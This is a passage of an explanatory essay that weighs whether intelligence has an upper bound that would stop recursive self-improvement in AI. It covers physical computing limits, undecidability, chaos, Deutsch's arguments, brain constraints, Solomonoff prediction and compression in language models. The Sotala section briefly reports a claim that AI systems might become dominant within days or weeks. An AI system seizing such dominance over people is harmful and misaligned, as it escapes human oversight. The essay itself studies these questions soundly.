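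Present chips are nowhere near Landauer's limit. The V100, a graphics processor that Carlsmith uses as an example, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOPs a second and draws up to about 300 watts. At Landauer's minimum, that power is enough for 10²³ erasures a second, or a billion for each FLOP, which is far more than the arithmetic requires. How much of this gap engineers could close is disputed. *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, a forum post, offers money for scrutiny of Cannell's claims about it, which cover losses in the connections between components and the problem of removing heat.

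Lloyd also calculates a limit that applies even to reversible computers. A physical system with average energy E takes at least πħ/2E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ logical operations a second. Parallel processing doesn't raise this limit, because spreading the same energy over more components makes each of them slower. A kilogram of matter has an energy of mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, so a one-kilogram computer cannot exceed 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. If it filled one litre, it could store about 2 × 10³¹ bits.

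Nobody expects to build such a machine. It would have to turn all its matter into energy, and Lloyd compares its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Correcting its errors alone would require a power throughput of 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd therefore also considers a computer made of ordinary matter, which stores one bit on each of the roughly 10²⁵ atomic nuclei in a kilogram and performs 10¹⁵ operations per bit per second. This still gives 10⁴⁰ operations a second, though reading and writing so much data would be a serious bottleneck.

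| Quantity | Rate per second |
|---|---|
| Probably enough to match the brain, according to Carlsmith | 10¹⁵ FLOPs |
| Landauer's limit at 20 watts and 300 kelvins | 7 × 10²¹ bit erasures |
| One kilogram of ordinary matter, according to Lloyd | 10⁴⁰ logical operations |
| One kilogram converted entirely into energy, according to Lloyd | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ logical operations |

A FLOP consists of many simpler logical operations, so these rows are not directly comparable either. But the differences are so large that the conversion hardly matters. If one FLOP took a million logical operations, a kilogram of ordinary matter at Lloyd's limit could still perform 10¹⁹ times Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOPs a second.

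More computation does not guarantee more intelligence, however. Walsh argues that a faster-thinking dog is still unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy answers that nobody has tested this, and that a dog with thousands of years of training might learn. Speech recognition is his better example, because an Intel 286 processor from the 1980s was too slow to do it live and a faster one can. Speed also matters more for a mind that can already do research. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a person. At that speed, a year's thinking would take about half a minute.

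The physical limits are therefore too remote to support premise 2 of the repaired objection. The premise could still be true, because intelligence might level off for some other reason long before computation reached those limits.

### Undecidable and intractable problems

Walsh argues from computational complexity that no computer, however powerful, could solve some problems. Some of these are *undecidable*, meaning no program can give the right answer in every case. The best-known example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever.

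The proof assumes that a program H could always answer the question correctly. A programmer could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text as input. D then runs forever if H answers "stops", and stops if H answers "runs forever". When D receives its own text, it stops if and only if it does not stop. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

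Walsh observes that no improvement in performance will change this. Yampolskiy replies that a system can be superintelligent without solving undecidable problems, and that there are plenty of solvable problems at every level of difficulty. The theorem also allows partial solutions. *What are the limits of superintelligence?*, a forum post, points out that a program that can answer "I don't know" can settle many cases of the halting problem, and that better programs can settle more. No such program can settle them all, so a self-improving system would always have harder cases to work on, rather than soon reaching a maximum.

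Yampolskiy also reports a more ambitious argument by the computer scientist Jiří Wiedermann. It uses the arithmetical hierarchy, which sorts undecidable problems into levels of increasing difficulty. The halting problem belongs to a low level, Σ₁. Deciding whether a given program halts on only finitely many inputs belongs to the next level, Σ₂. Wiedermann argues that Σ₂ is an upper bound on human-level intelligence and that machines will not get beyond it in practice. He still expects future machines to be much faster and more reliable than people at solving the problems people can solve. Even if he places the human mind correctly in this hierarchy, that would leave a great deal of room for self-improvement.

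Other problems can be solved by a general method, but it takes far too long. Suppose someone has to set n switches to on or off to satisfy a long list of conditions. Checking one arrangement is easy, but there are 2ⁿ of them. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve every case of this problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of n. This would follow from the unproven conjecture that P ≠ NP.

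If the conjecture is true, more computing power helps little with the hardest cases. A computer that checked 10¹⁵ arrangements a second could try every arrangement of 74 switches within a year. One that checked 10⁴⁰ a second, the rate Lloyd gives for a kilogram of ordinary matter, could try every arrangement of 157, only 83 more switches for a speed 10²⁵ times as high.

In 2017 Yampolskiy suggested that quantum computers, or hypothetical machines more powerful than any ordinary computer, would avoid most of these limits, but this is too optimistic. A quantum computer can search through N arrangements in roughly √N steps, which would raise the limit from 157 switches to about 315. It cannot solve undecidable problems, because an ordinary computer could simulate it, given enough time. Nobody knows of a physical device that could compute what ordinary computers cannot.

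Exhaustive search is rarely the best method, though. Walsh himself notes that complexity theory is largely about worst cases, while AI relies on heuristics, or rules of thumb, that often work in practice. For example, simplified mathematical versions of protein folding are intractable in the worst case, yet DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 accurately predicts the shapes of many real proteins because it learned from the shapes of known ones. This also counts against Yampolskiy's 2015 claim that better solutions to such problems will come from more hardware, not higher intelligence.

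Walsh answers that there are fundamental limits to the quality of heuristics too. In the switch example, suppose each condition concerns three different switches and fails for only one of their eight possible settings. Tossing a coin for each switch will then satisfy seven-eighths of the conditions on average. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can guarantee a higher fixed share in every case, even when some arrangement would satisfy all the conditions. On this task, a method that involves no intelligence comes close to the best possible guarantee. Premise 2 is therefore true of some problems, but these results do not establish it for the whole range of tasks a general-purpose system might work on.

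### Chaos and prediction

Some questions have an answer that reasoning alone cannot reach, because the answer depends on facts that nobody can measure precisely enough. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in the description of the present grow exponentially. Suppose that forecast errors double every two days and that a forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. The gain from better measurement is then

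extra days = 2 × log₂(improvement in precision)

Measurements a thousand times more precise extend a forecast by about 20 days, the time an error takes to double ten times and grow 1,024-fold. A millionfold improvement extends it by about 40 days. To see an extra year ahead, forecasters would have to reduce their initial errors by a factor of about 10⁵⁵, far more than is possible when matter is made of discrete atoms.

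More intelligence can correct mistakes in the forecasting model and choose better places to measure. Once the model is right, more intelligence cannot improve the forecast from the same measurements. This limit may not matter, because many goals do not depend on precise forecasts. Nobody can predict the day of a flood a year in advance, but engineers can estimate how often floods occur and build a dam.

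Ord extends the point to predicting other agents. Against an opponent who picks rock, paper or scissors at random, even the best conceivable predictor wins no more than one game in three on average. Every player who understands the odds is already at that maximum.

### Which limits apply to people as well

Undecidability, intractability and chaos apply to people as much as to machines. A person with a pencil and unlimited paper can carry out any computation that a computer can, and according to the Church–Turing thesis, which Yampolskiy cites, a computer can carry out any computation that such a person can. The speed of light and Landauer's limit apply to brains too. Because people and machines share these limits, they do not imply that machines must stay close to the human level, which may itself be far below the limits. One reader of *What are the limits of superintelligence?* similarly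 objected that the post had argued convincingly that limits exist but had no strong argument about how far improvement could go.

Some of the lower ceilings apply only to machines, such as those set by future progress in silicon chips and by the amount of human writing available to train neural networks. Other limits apply only to people, whose neurons are slow and whose skulls must fit through the birth canal. Walsh expects the physical limits on electronic machines to be much higher than the biological limits on brains. Power supply is the simplest example, since a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains.

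## Whether the limit lies near human intelligence

If an AI starts at the human level, the repaired objection works only if the highest possible intelligence is not much higher. The physicist David Deutsch comes close to claiming this in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that people can understand anything that has an explanation. If he is right, no other mind could understand something that people never could, and an AI could exceed people only in speed and memory.

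### Deutsch's universal explainers

The forum post *david deutsch on universal explainers and ai* quotes Deutsch's reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who had speculated that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch writes that if people lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If people would still fail with unlimited help of this kind, he argues, then part of the world has no explanation, and he compares believing that to believing in the supernatural. But this last step assumes that people with enough speed and memory could grasp any explanation, which Rees denies. Something could have an explanation that only another kind of mind can grasp.

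In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch argues that the brain can run any program that any computer can run, given enough time and memory. Suppose another mind had a special circuit for mathematical insight. The circuit would only receive signals and send out others, so a computer could calculate the same outputs, and engineers could connect that computer to a brain without the circuit. The only remaining differences in hardware would be speed and memory, and people could add both.

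This part of the argument rests on well-established results about computation. His claim about software is more tentative. He guesses that humans gained the ability to explain things in a single jump, and that any true AI would have the same general ability. He says he knows of no plausible argument that the attributes involved can be achieved separately, so he "tentatively" assumes they cannot.

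A person can also run a program without understanding what it does. One commenter on the forum post points out that a small child could learn to carry out every step of Boolean logic without knowing why the steps matter. Similarly, a mathematician with a computer might check every line of a million-page proof and still not see why the theorem is true, because nobody can keep enough of the proof in mind at once. Deutsch would answer that more memory solves this problem. Perhaps it does, but a mathematician with that much memory would be far more capable than any existing person.

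Patel also questions whether everyone can explain everything. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans scored at the lowest level of a national literacy survey, and people at that level cannot do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. Patel asks whether these people could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, except for those with brain defects. He thinks most of them lack the right knowledge and culture, which they could acquire, just as some of his relatives learned new languages when they had to migrate. Patel replies that the IQs of identical twins raised apart have a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests that people differ in hardware. Deutsch suggests that some unidentified trait the twins share might lead different parents to treat them alike.

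The repaired objection fails no matter which of them is right about the twins. Deutsch puts the person who cannot add up a deposit slip and the inventor of a quantum algorithm in the same class of universal explainers. Members of that class therefore differ enormously in what they can do, so belonging to it does not place anyone near the top. All desktop computers can run the same programs in principle, but that doesn't mean the first one on the market was close to the best possible.

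### What speed and memory could do alone

Even if Deutsch is right about understanding, a self-improving AI could still get faster. The Foresight Institute's blog post *Intelligence and the Chinese Room* distinguishes gains in speed from improvements to the program itself. It uses the philosopher John Searle's thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. Searle used the room to argue that running a program is not enough for understanding. In the post's version, the rules make up a recursively self-improving superintelligence. The program can rewrite its rules and add any number of cards and files, but the man never handles the cards any faster.

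The post then defines the program's efficiency as

efficiency = intelligence ÷ operations per second

where "intelligence" includes speed, as it does on an ordinary IQ test. The post argues that efficiency must have an upper bound. If better rules could speed up the program without limit, a man shuffling cards could eventually hold a conversation in real time, which the post takes to be clearly impossible. A slightly different argument makes the bound more certain. The man has to handle at least one card for every few characters that he reads or writes, and no set of rules can save him that work.

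The bound could still be a long way off. The post puts the room's slowdown at probably a quadrillion to one, so a reply that takes a person two seconds would take the room about 63 million years. Rules a million times more efficient would cut this to 63 years, which is still far too slow for conversation. The room's failure to talk in real time therefore does not rule out a millionfold improvement in the program. The post does not estimate where the bound lies.

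The definition implies that intelligence equals efficiency multiplied by operations per second. So even an AI with the most efficient program possible could become more intelligent in this sense by running on faster hardware, and hardware is far from its physical limits. Suppose human researchers already think as efficiently as anything can, and an AI matches their efficiency. A hundred copies, each running ten times as fast as a person, would do a thousand researcher-years of thinking each year. If some of that work went into better chips, the next generation of copies would run faster still. This would be RSI even though no copy ever had a kind of thought that people cannot have.

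Extra thinking time might be worth less than this suggests. The writer Ted Chiang, quoted in cowtrix's *Why Computers Probably Will Make Themselves Smarter*, imagines an AI that is as capable as an average programmer and runs a hundred times faster for a year. He compares this to locking an average person in a room for a century with a single programming task. Cowtrix replies that the comparison is misleading because people can't attach a second brain to their own, whereas developers can improve a machine-learning model by giving it more computing power. Developers could also run many AIs that share their results, as researchers at an institute do.

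Deutsch does not expect AI to bring a radical change, since there are already billions of humans. The forum page *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* answers that digital minds would have advantages that billions of separate people lack, such as speed, easy copying and a shared goal. Deutsch also expects people to keep up by using the same technology to speed up their own thinking. Patel doubts that human memory and speed can be expanded so easily, and the forum page similarly objects that engineers cannot install an AI's algorithm in their own neurons. If Deutsch is right, people would keep up with AIs because both kept improving, not because intelligence had reached a limit.

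### The brain's physical constraints

The case against a limit near the human level starts with the brain as a physical organ. Kaj Sotala, in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), lists several constraints on it that have nothing to do with how useful more intelligence would be:

- The birth canal limits the size of a baby's head.
- Brain tissue uses a lot of energy. The brain makes up about 2 percent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 percent of the body's energy at rest.
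- Nerve signals are slow. Even at 100 metres a second, a signal takes 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre travels 300 kilometres in that time.
- Wiring takes up a growing share of the space as a brain gets bigger. If every neuron stayed connected to the same proportion of the others, twice as many neurons would need four times as many connections.
- Very thin nerve fibres are unreliable. The channels that let charged particles through their walls sometimes open at random, and in a thin enough fibre this can set off a false signal. Evolution therefore cannot fit in more neurons simply by making them ever smaller.

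Sotala sees no obvious reason why more intelligence should stop being useful at the level these constraints happen to allow.

This is an argument about likelihood, and it assumes that the constraints are what kept human intelligence from going higher. Sotala mentions that the returns to intelligence may instead have been diminishing all along, but remained large enough for bigger brains to keep evolving. In that case, removing the constraints would help less. Machines also face some of these constraints, including wiring and energy use, but a data centre's size is not limited by a birth canal, and its energy supply is not limited to what one animal can eat.

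### When evolution stopped

Bostrom makes a related argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could have started a technological civilisation than to the most intelligent one possible. Evolution raised our ancestors' intelligence slowly, over millions of years. Once a species could build a technological society, it did so before evolution could make it much more intelligent. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, or roughly 480 generations, and modern science about 16 generations ago. The first species to build such a society should therefore be only just intelligent enough to do it.

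If humans were the first to cross the threshold, nothing more intelligent would have had time to evolve. This would explain why nature contains nothing far more intelligent than a person, a fact that sceptics sometimes cite as evidence of a limit.

The fossil record complicates the argument because *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and its brain was already about as large as ours long before anyone farmed. Technology is therefore not why brains stopped growing. Evolution may have reached a balance between the benefits of a larger brain and its drawbacks, such as needing more food and making birth more dangerous. That balance would be a local maximum for an animal like us, but the same drawbacks do not apply to machines.

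Evolution may also have selected for something other than scientific ability. Deutsch (2019) suggests that our ancestors' memory grew because they needed to imitate complicated new behaviour, such as ways of making things. No living ape can imitate behaviour this complicated. If he is right, science is a late by-product of an ability that evolved for copying other people. It would be surprising if such a by-product were close to the best that physics allows, though it is possible.

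The comparison with chimpanzees also suggests how much a modest change can achieve. Sotala reports Yudkowsky's argument that, because a human brain is only four times the size of a chimpanzee's, linear gains in ability cannot always require exponentially more hardware. Yudkowsky also thinks that better mental algorithms were necessary, because evolution can enlarge a brain quickly and would have produced humans much sooner if size had been enough. But the step from ape to human does not establish that another step of the same size exists. Bostrom believes that the gap between an average person and a genius is tiny on the full scale of possible minds, but *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* points out that this does not show how long an AI would take to cross it.

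### What experts do, and how far AI could exceed them

In a paper in *Physica Scripta*, Sotala tries to get beyond arguments from coincidence by asking what human expertise consists of and which parts of it a machine could improve. He treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will best further one's goals.

Research suggests that experts rarely compare all the options. They recognise a situation and know what to expect and what to do. In one of Sotala's examples, a fire lieutenant ordered his crew out of a house because something felt wrong, and the floor then collapsed. The fire was in a basement he did not know existed. He had noticed that the room was too hot and quiet for a kitchen fire, and that water had little effect. When a situation is unfamiliar, experts imagine how it arose and how it might develop. Sotala therefore divides expertise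 into recognising patterns and running mental simulations.

His main evidence about simulation comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. Participants gave probabilities for events such as whether Greece would leave the EU by a certain date. The project scored them with the Brier score. If a forecaster gives probability p to what actually happens, the score on a yes-or-no question is

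Brier score = 2 × (1 − p)²

so a perfect forecast scores 0, a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.5, and a confident mistake can score up to 2.

At the end of the first year, the best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, had a score of 0.25, against 0.37 for the others. Someone who always gave the right answer a probability of 65 percent would score 0.25, and someone who always gave it 57 percent would score 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07, which corresponds to always giving the right answer 81 percent. They also predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the others predicted events 100 days ahead. Scores from different years are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others, but this does not affect comparisons between the two groups in the same year.

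The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala quotes in the 2016 preprint of the paper, treats the build-up of forecasting errors as a fundamental limit on intelligent decisions. Ordinary forecasters were clearly not close to this limit, because the superforecasters made useful forecasts three times as far ahead without better instruments or, in most cases, special knowledge of the subject. The superforecasters may have been closer, since Tetlock found that the accuracy of political forecasts falls towards chance three to five years ahead.

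Sotala expects AI to do better still because people can hold so little in mind. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, mental simulations usually involve no more than about three causes and six steps. Computer models can have tens of thousands of variables, though Sotala expects that flexibly combining different kinds of model would take much more memory and computing power. An AI could also investigate many possibilities at once and pool the results. In the first year, teams of human forecasters scored 0.05 to 0.10 points better than individuals with similar training, even though they had to share what they knew by reading and writing.

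More memory hardware would not be enough. Sotala notes that differences in people's working memory may reflect how well they separate relevant from irrelevant information, which is partly a matter of software. His case therefore assumes that someone, or the AI itself, can find better algorithms for filtering information.

He says less about how far pattern recognition could go, but points out that a subject can become predictable once people know what to look for. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed good theories. A more capable AI might similarly be able to predict other subjects that seem unpredictable to people.

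To see whether extra ability stops helping within the human range, Sotala looks at the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which has followed more than 5,000 exceptionally talented people over several decades.

| Group | Earned a doctorate | Tenure at a top-50 US university | Earned a patent |
|---|---|---|---|
| General population | about 1% | – | 1% |
| Lowest quarter of the top 1% | 20% | 0.4% | 3.8% |
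| Highest quarter of the top 1% | 32% | 3% | 7.5% |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | – | – | 19% |

The benefits do not level off anywhere in this range. But universities have a fixed number of tenured posts and give them to whoever ranks highest, so a small difference in ability could produce a large difference in outcomes. Patents are better evidence, although talented people may also get better teachers and jobs, which could contribute to their patents. The trend also might not continue beyond the human range.

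Sotala concludes that AI could become substantially better than human experts in many fields, and that it could learn considerably faster from the same data. He does not say by how much. He expects sharply diminishing returns to learning speed at some point, and writes that nobody knows whether that point is near the human level. In the preprint's bolder abstract, he described the limits of prediction as not much of a "meaningful upper bound" and considered it plausible that AI systems might become dominant within days or weeks. He dropped both claims from the revised abstract.

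### Where machines have passed people

Comparisons between machines and people test the premise more directly, at least for particular tasks. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years when DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players, by four games to one in 2016. Sotala attributes much of AlphaGo's strength to what it had learned about which board patterns lead to victory. Professionals found some of its moves creative and new. After centuries of practice and competition, the best human play was still far enough below the maximum for a machine to surpass it.

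Machines can also surpass people at tasks that are less like games. In 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a program with people at judging personality. Volunteers filled in a questionnaire about themselves, the program predicted their answers from the Facebook pages they had "liked", and some of their friends filled in a shorter questionnaire about them. The program's judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with the volunteers' own answers, compared with 0.49 for the friends' judgements. The lead was small, and what people say about themselves is an imperfect standard, but the program was ahead at a task that humans do all their lives.

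A lead of this kind shows that human performance is not the maximum at that task. It does not show how much room for improvement there is at other tasks, because the tasks that machines master first are not a random sample. Sotala observes that AI methods do best where success is clearly and objectively defined. Human experts depend on similar conditions. The psychologist James Shanteau found that experience produces real skill in fields such as chess, accounting and weather forecasting, but much less in clinical psychology, stockbroking and intelligence analysis, where feedback is slow or missing. An AI working in those fields would often lack the same feedback.

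AI research includes work with fast feedback and work with slow feedback. A programmer learns within seconds whether the code runs, but a researcher may need years to learn whether a line of research was worth pursuing. The repaired objection depends on whether there is room above the human level in this mixture of skills, and a victory at Go is little evidence about that. Human superiority at a task is also little evidence of a ceiling, since people were still the best Go players in 2015, shortly before AI surpassed them.

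## Intelligence as finding patterns

The pattern-finding view holds that intelligence is detecting regularities and using them to predict and act. Whether this view supports recursive self-improvement depends on what counts as a pattern. Computer science has a definition of a pattern that doesn't depend on what people notice.

### What a pattern is

A pattern is a regularity that allows a shorter description. For example, the 15-character Python program `print("01"*500)` (120 bits) outputs a string of 1,000 bits that alternates between 0 and 1. Printing a million alternating bits takes only three more characters. Anyone who has found this pattern can also predict the next bit.

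Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,000 times and writes down the results as bits. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible strings but fewer than 2⁹⁹⁰ programs shorter than 990 bits, and each program outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. For nearly all the others, the shortest program is little more than a "print" command followed by the whole string, and the first 1,000 tosses don't help predict the next one.

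A string can look random and still have a pattern. The first 1,000 binary digits of π look like coin tosses, but a short program can calculate them. Whether anyone finds the pattern depends on who or what is looking. *The KoLMogorov Test* (Yoran, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of 74 numbers between 0 and 255, which take up 592 bits. Part of the list goes up in threes (110, 113, 116 and so on), another part in ones, and another in fives, and the end repeats some earlier numbers. The standard compression program gzip, which looks mainly for repeated stretches and common characters, cannot shorten the list at all. A language model's predictions reduce it to 416 bits, and a short program that encodes the rules takes 320.

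Some psychological theories make a similar claim about brains. Jeff Hawkins's *On Intelligence* (2004) proposes that the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, stores sequences of patterns and constantly predicts its next input. Ray Kurzweil's *How to Create a Mind* (2012) describes the neocortex as a hierarchy of about 300 million pattern recognisers. Low-level recognisers respond to the strokes of a letter, and higher ones respond to letters and words. After "appl", the recogniser for "apple" primes those below it to detect an "e". Both theories fit Sotala's account of experts as people who recognise situations, but they are hypotheses, and the mathematical version of the claim does not depend on them.

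### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The mathematical version comes from Ray Solomonoff, who published a general method of prediction in 1964. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, explain the method and argue that it essentially solves the problem of how to learn from experience. It has four steps:

1. List every program that a fixed general-purpose computer can run.
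2. Give each program a weight of 2^(−length), with the length in bits. This is the chance of producing the program by tossing a coin for each bit.
3. Discard every program whose output does not begin with the data observed so far.
4. Add up the remaining weight behind each possible next bit, and use the shares as probabilities.

As a formula, the total weight behind the data x is

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

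and the probability that the next bit is 1 is M(x1) ÷ (M(x0) + M(x1)), where x1 means the data followed by a 1.

Suppose the data so far are 01010 and, to keep the sum short, that only three programs exist:

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 3 bits | 1/8 | Discarded at the second bit |
| Alternate 0 and 1 forever | 5 bits | 1/32 | 1 |
| Alternate for five bits, then print 0 forever | 9 bits | 1/512 | 0 |

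The second program has 16 times the weight of the third, so the probability of a 1 is 16/17, or about 94 percent. If a 1 comes next, it rules out the third program as well.

Rathmanner and Hutter derive the preference for short programs from treating programs equally, so it isn't a separate assumption. Suppose every program of exactly 100 bits has the same weight. A 60-bit program can be extended to 100 bits in 2⁴⁰ ways by adding bits that the computer never reads, while a 90-bit program can be extended in only 2¹⁰ ways, so the shorter program gets 2³⁰ times as much weight. The result still depends on which computer runs the programs, a difficulty that also affects Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence.

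Solomonoff's method makes a limited total error if some computable process μ generates the data. At each step, take the difference between the probability the method gives and the true one, and square it. Then, on average,

sum of squared differences ≤ K(μ) × ln 2

where K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the process. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* describes this theorem as the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity. For a process that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the sum is at most 693, however long the data continue. The method can therefore be wrong by 0.1 or more on an average of at most 69,300 predictions. In a sequence of a million bits, this leaves at least 93 percent of the predictions closer than that.

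### A maximum that no machine can reach

Like AIXI, which is built on it, Solomonoff's predictor gives the upper-bound objection a best performance at a very general task. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, include a short proof that no computable rival can beat it by more than a constant. A standard way to score predictors is by their loss, which is −log₂ of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Giving the right bit a probability of 1/2 costs one bit of loss, and giving it 1/8 costs three. Solomonoff's mixture includes every rival, each with a weight that depends on its length, so

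Solomonoff's loss ≤ rival's loss + length of the rival's program

A rival program 10,000 bits long can never lead by more than 10,000 bits in total. Over a billion predictions, that is an average of at most a hundred-thousandth of a bit per prediction. Schmidhuber's paper *The New AI* reports a similar result for the number of wrong predictions, and that result holds even against a predictor that knows the true probabilities.

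But no computer can run the method. It would have to check infinitely many programs, and because of the halting problem, it could not always determine whether a program would produce more output. A computer can approximate M(x) from below by running more programs for longer, but it cannot determine how close the approximation is.

The objector can also argue that any fixed set of data has a shortest description, and that a system that has found it has no further pattern to find. But no general method can confirm that a system has found the shortest description, and, as with Chollet's measure, this limit does not apply to new data. Solomonoff's predictor is a maximum that computers can approach in some respects but never reach. Among the predictors that a computer can run, there is no maximum.

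### Why no computable predictor is the best

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave the proof in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006). He counts a predictor as having learned a sequence if it predicts every bit correctly from some point on. Even with unlimited time, memory and data, every computable predictor fails to learn some computable sequence.

We can construct such a sequence by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of what it predicts. For example, a simple predictor might predict 0 at first and then always predict that the last bit will repeat. Its first prediction is 0, so the sequence begins with 1. It then predicts another 1, so the next bit is 0, and so on. The result is 101010..., and the predictor is wrong every time. If the predictor is computable, a program can carry out this procedure, so the sequence is computable too.

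A programmer can repair the predictor by adding a rule that predicts 101010... will continue as long as the data match it, and uses the old method otherwise. The new predictor learns every sequence the old one did, plus this one. But the same trick works against the new predictor, this time producing 010101.... A programmer can improve any computable predictor in this way, so none is the best.

Legg also proves that more powerful predictors have to be more complex. The program that generates the sequence a predictor fails on is only slightly longer than the predictor, since it needs just a few extra instructions to reverse the predictions. So a predictor with a description of n bits must fail on some sequence with a description of about n bits, and one that learns every sequence up to a million bits of complexity must have about a million bits of complexity itself. Legg constructs such a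 predictor by running all programs up to the required length side by side and following one that fits the data.

This shows that general prediction has no highest computable level, but it supports RSI less than it first appears to. Each repair adds only one artificial sequence, and learning to predict where an earlier predictor fails has little practical value. Legg also shows that sequences requiring complex predictors take enormously long to compute. If a program can produce the nth bit of a sequence in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, one fixed and fairly simple predictor can learn the sequence by trying all programs of up to n bits. At the hundredth bit, however, this predictor could need about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps, which would take a kilogram of matter nearly 400 years even at Lloyd's limit.

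For real machines, then, the main difficulty is finding patterns quickly enough. Legg's argument still applies, because reversing a predicted bit takes almost no time. Any predictor with a fixed time limit fails on some sequence that takes only slightly longer than that limit to generate, so there are always more patterns for a faster or better-organised predictor to learn.

Legg's last result is that, beyond a certain complexity, nobody can prove that a particular predictor learns all sequences up to that complexity, even when it does. He puts this limit at around 1,000 bits for reasonable systems of mathematics, and concludes that developing very general prediction algorithms must at some point become mainly experimental. A self-improving system would face the same limit and would have to test its successors' general ability rather than prove it.

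### Compression and ability in language models

Language models make it possible to test the link between patterns and ability. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Arithmetic coding uses these probabilities to compress text. The coder starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice that belongs to the actual token, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and continues to the end of the text, where it writes down a binary number inside the last slice. The better the model's predictions, the wider the last slice and the fewer digits the number needs. A receiver with the same model can reverse the process to recover the text.

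Delétang and colleagues tried this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that DeepMind had trained mainly on text. They used a gigabyte each of Wikipedia, photographs, recorded speech and random data. Their main results, as a percentage of the original size, were:

| Data | Chinchilla 70B | Best conventional program |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.3 | 23.0 |
| Photographs | 48.0 | 57.9 |
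| Speech | 21.0 | 29.9 |
| Random data | 100.8 | 100.0 |

The paper's abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4 percent for photographs and 16.4 percent for speech. On either set of figures, a model trained mainly on text beat PNG and FLAC, which engineers designed for images and sound. A much smaller model trained only on Wikipedia made the photographs about twice as large. Chinchilla had apparently learned something more general about finding regularities in the data it was given.

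These figures leave out the size of the model, about 140 gigabytes. If the receiver also needs a copy of Chinchilla, the compressed gigabyte and the model together take up about 140 times the original size. Kolmogorov complexity counts the whole program, so by that standard Chinchilla had not compressed the data. It would save space overall only with terabytes of data or more.

The result for sound has not generalized well. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) applied the same method to a wider range of recordings, using models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, and FLAC compressed better in nearly every case. On one set of bird recordings, FLAC reduced the data to about a sixth of their size and the language model to about a quarter. The language model compressed better than FLAC on one set of speech recordings. These models were smaller than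 Chinchilla 70B, but going from 7 to 13 billion parameters gave little improvement and often made compression worse.

Language models that compress text better also tend to score higher on tests of ability. In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared 31 models on 12 tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They also measured how many bits per character each model needed to compress recent web pages, code and mathematics papers that it was unlikely to have seen in training. The correlation between bits per character and average test score was about −0.95, which is negative because better compressors need fewer bits.

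Later work supports a close but nonlinear relationship between compression and test scores. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear correlation when it put newer programming models through the earlier test. With a wider set of programming tasks and brief training to make all the models format their answers properly, it found a correlation of −0.956 between bits per character and the logarithm of the score. The paper suggests that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. *Information Capacity* (2025) ranked newer open models by how efficiently they compress text and found that the highest-ranked models also did well on other tasks, but it notes that the relationship weakens when the text is unlike the task. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) proposes extending the measure to whole systems with search, tools and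 checkers.

These correlations do not show that compression makes a model capable, because using more data and computing power tends to improve both a model's compression and its scores. Huang and colleagues also excluded models fine-tuned as assistants, because such models no longer predict arbitrary text well. If intelligence were simply compression, this fine-tuning would make a model less intelligent even when it made the model better at solving problems. More plausibly, learning to compress gives a model many useful patterns, and further training teaches it to use them.

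Good compression does not always give good prediction either. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, prove that a next-token predictor is equivalent, to within two bits, to a compressor whose compressed files sort in the same order as the originals. Arithmetic coding preserves this order, but many compressors do not. For compressors in general, the equivalence fails if one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, as most cryptographers believe they do.

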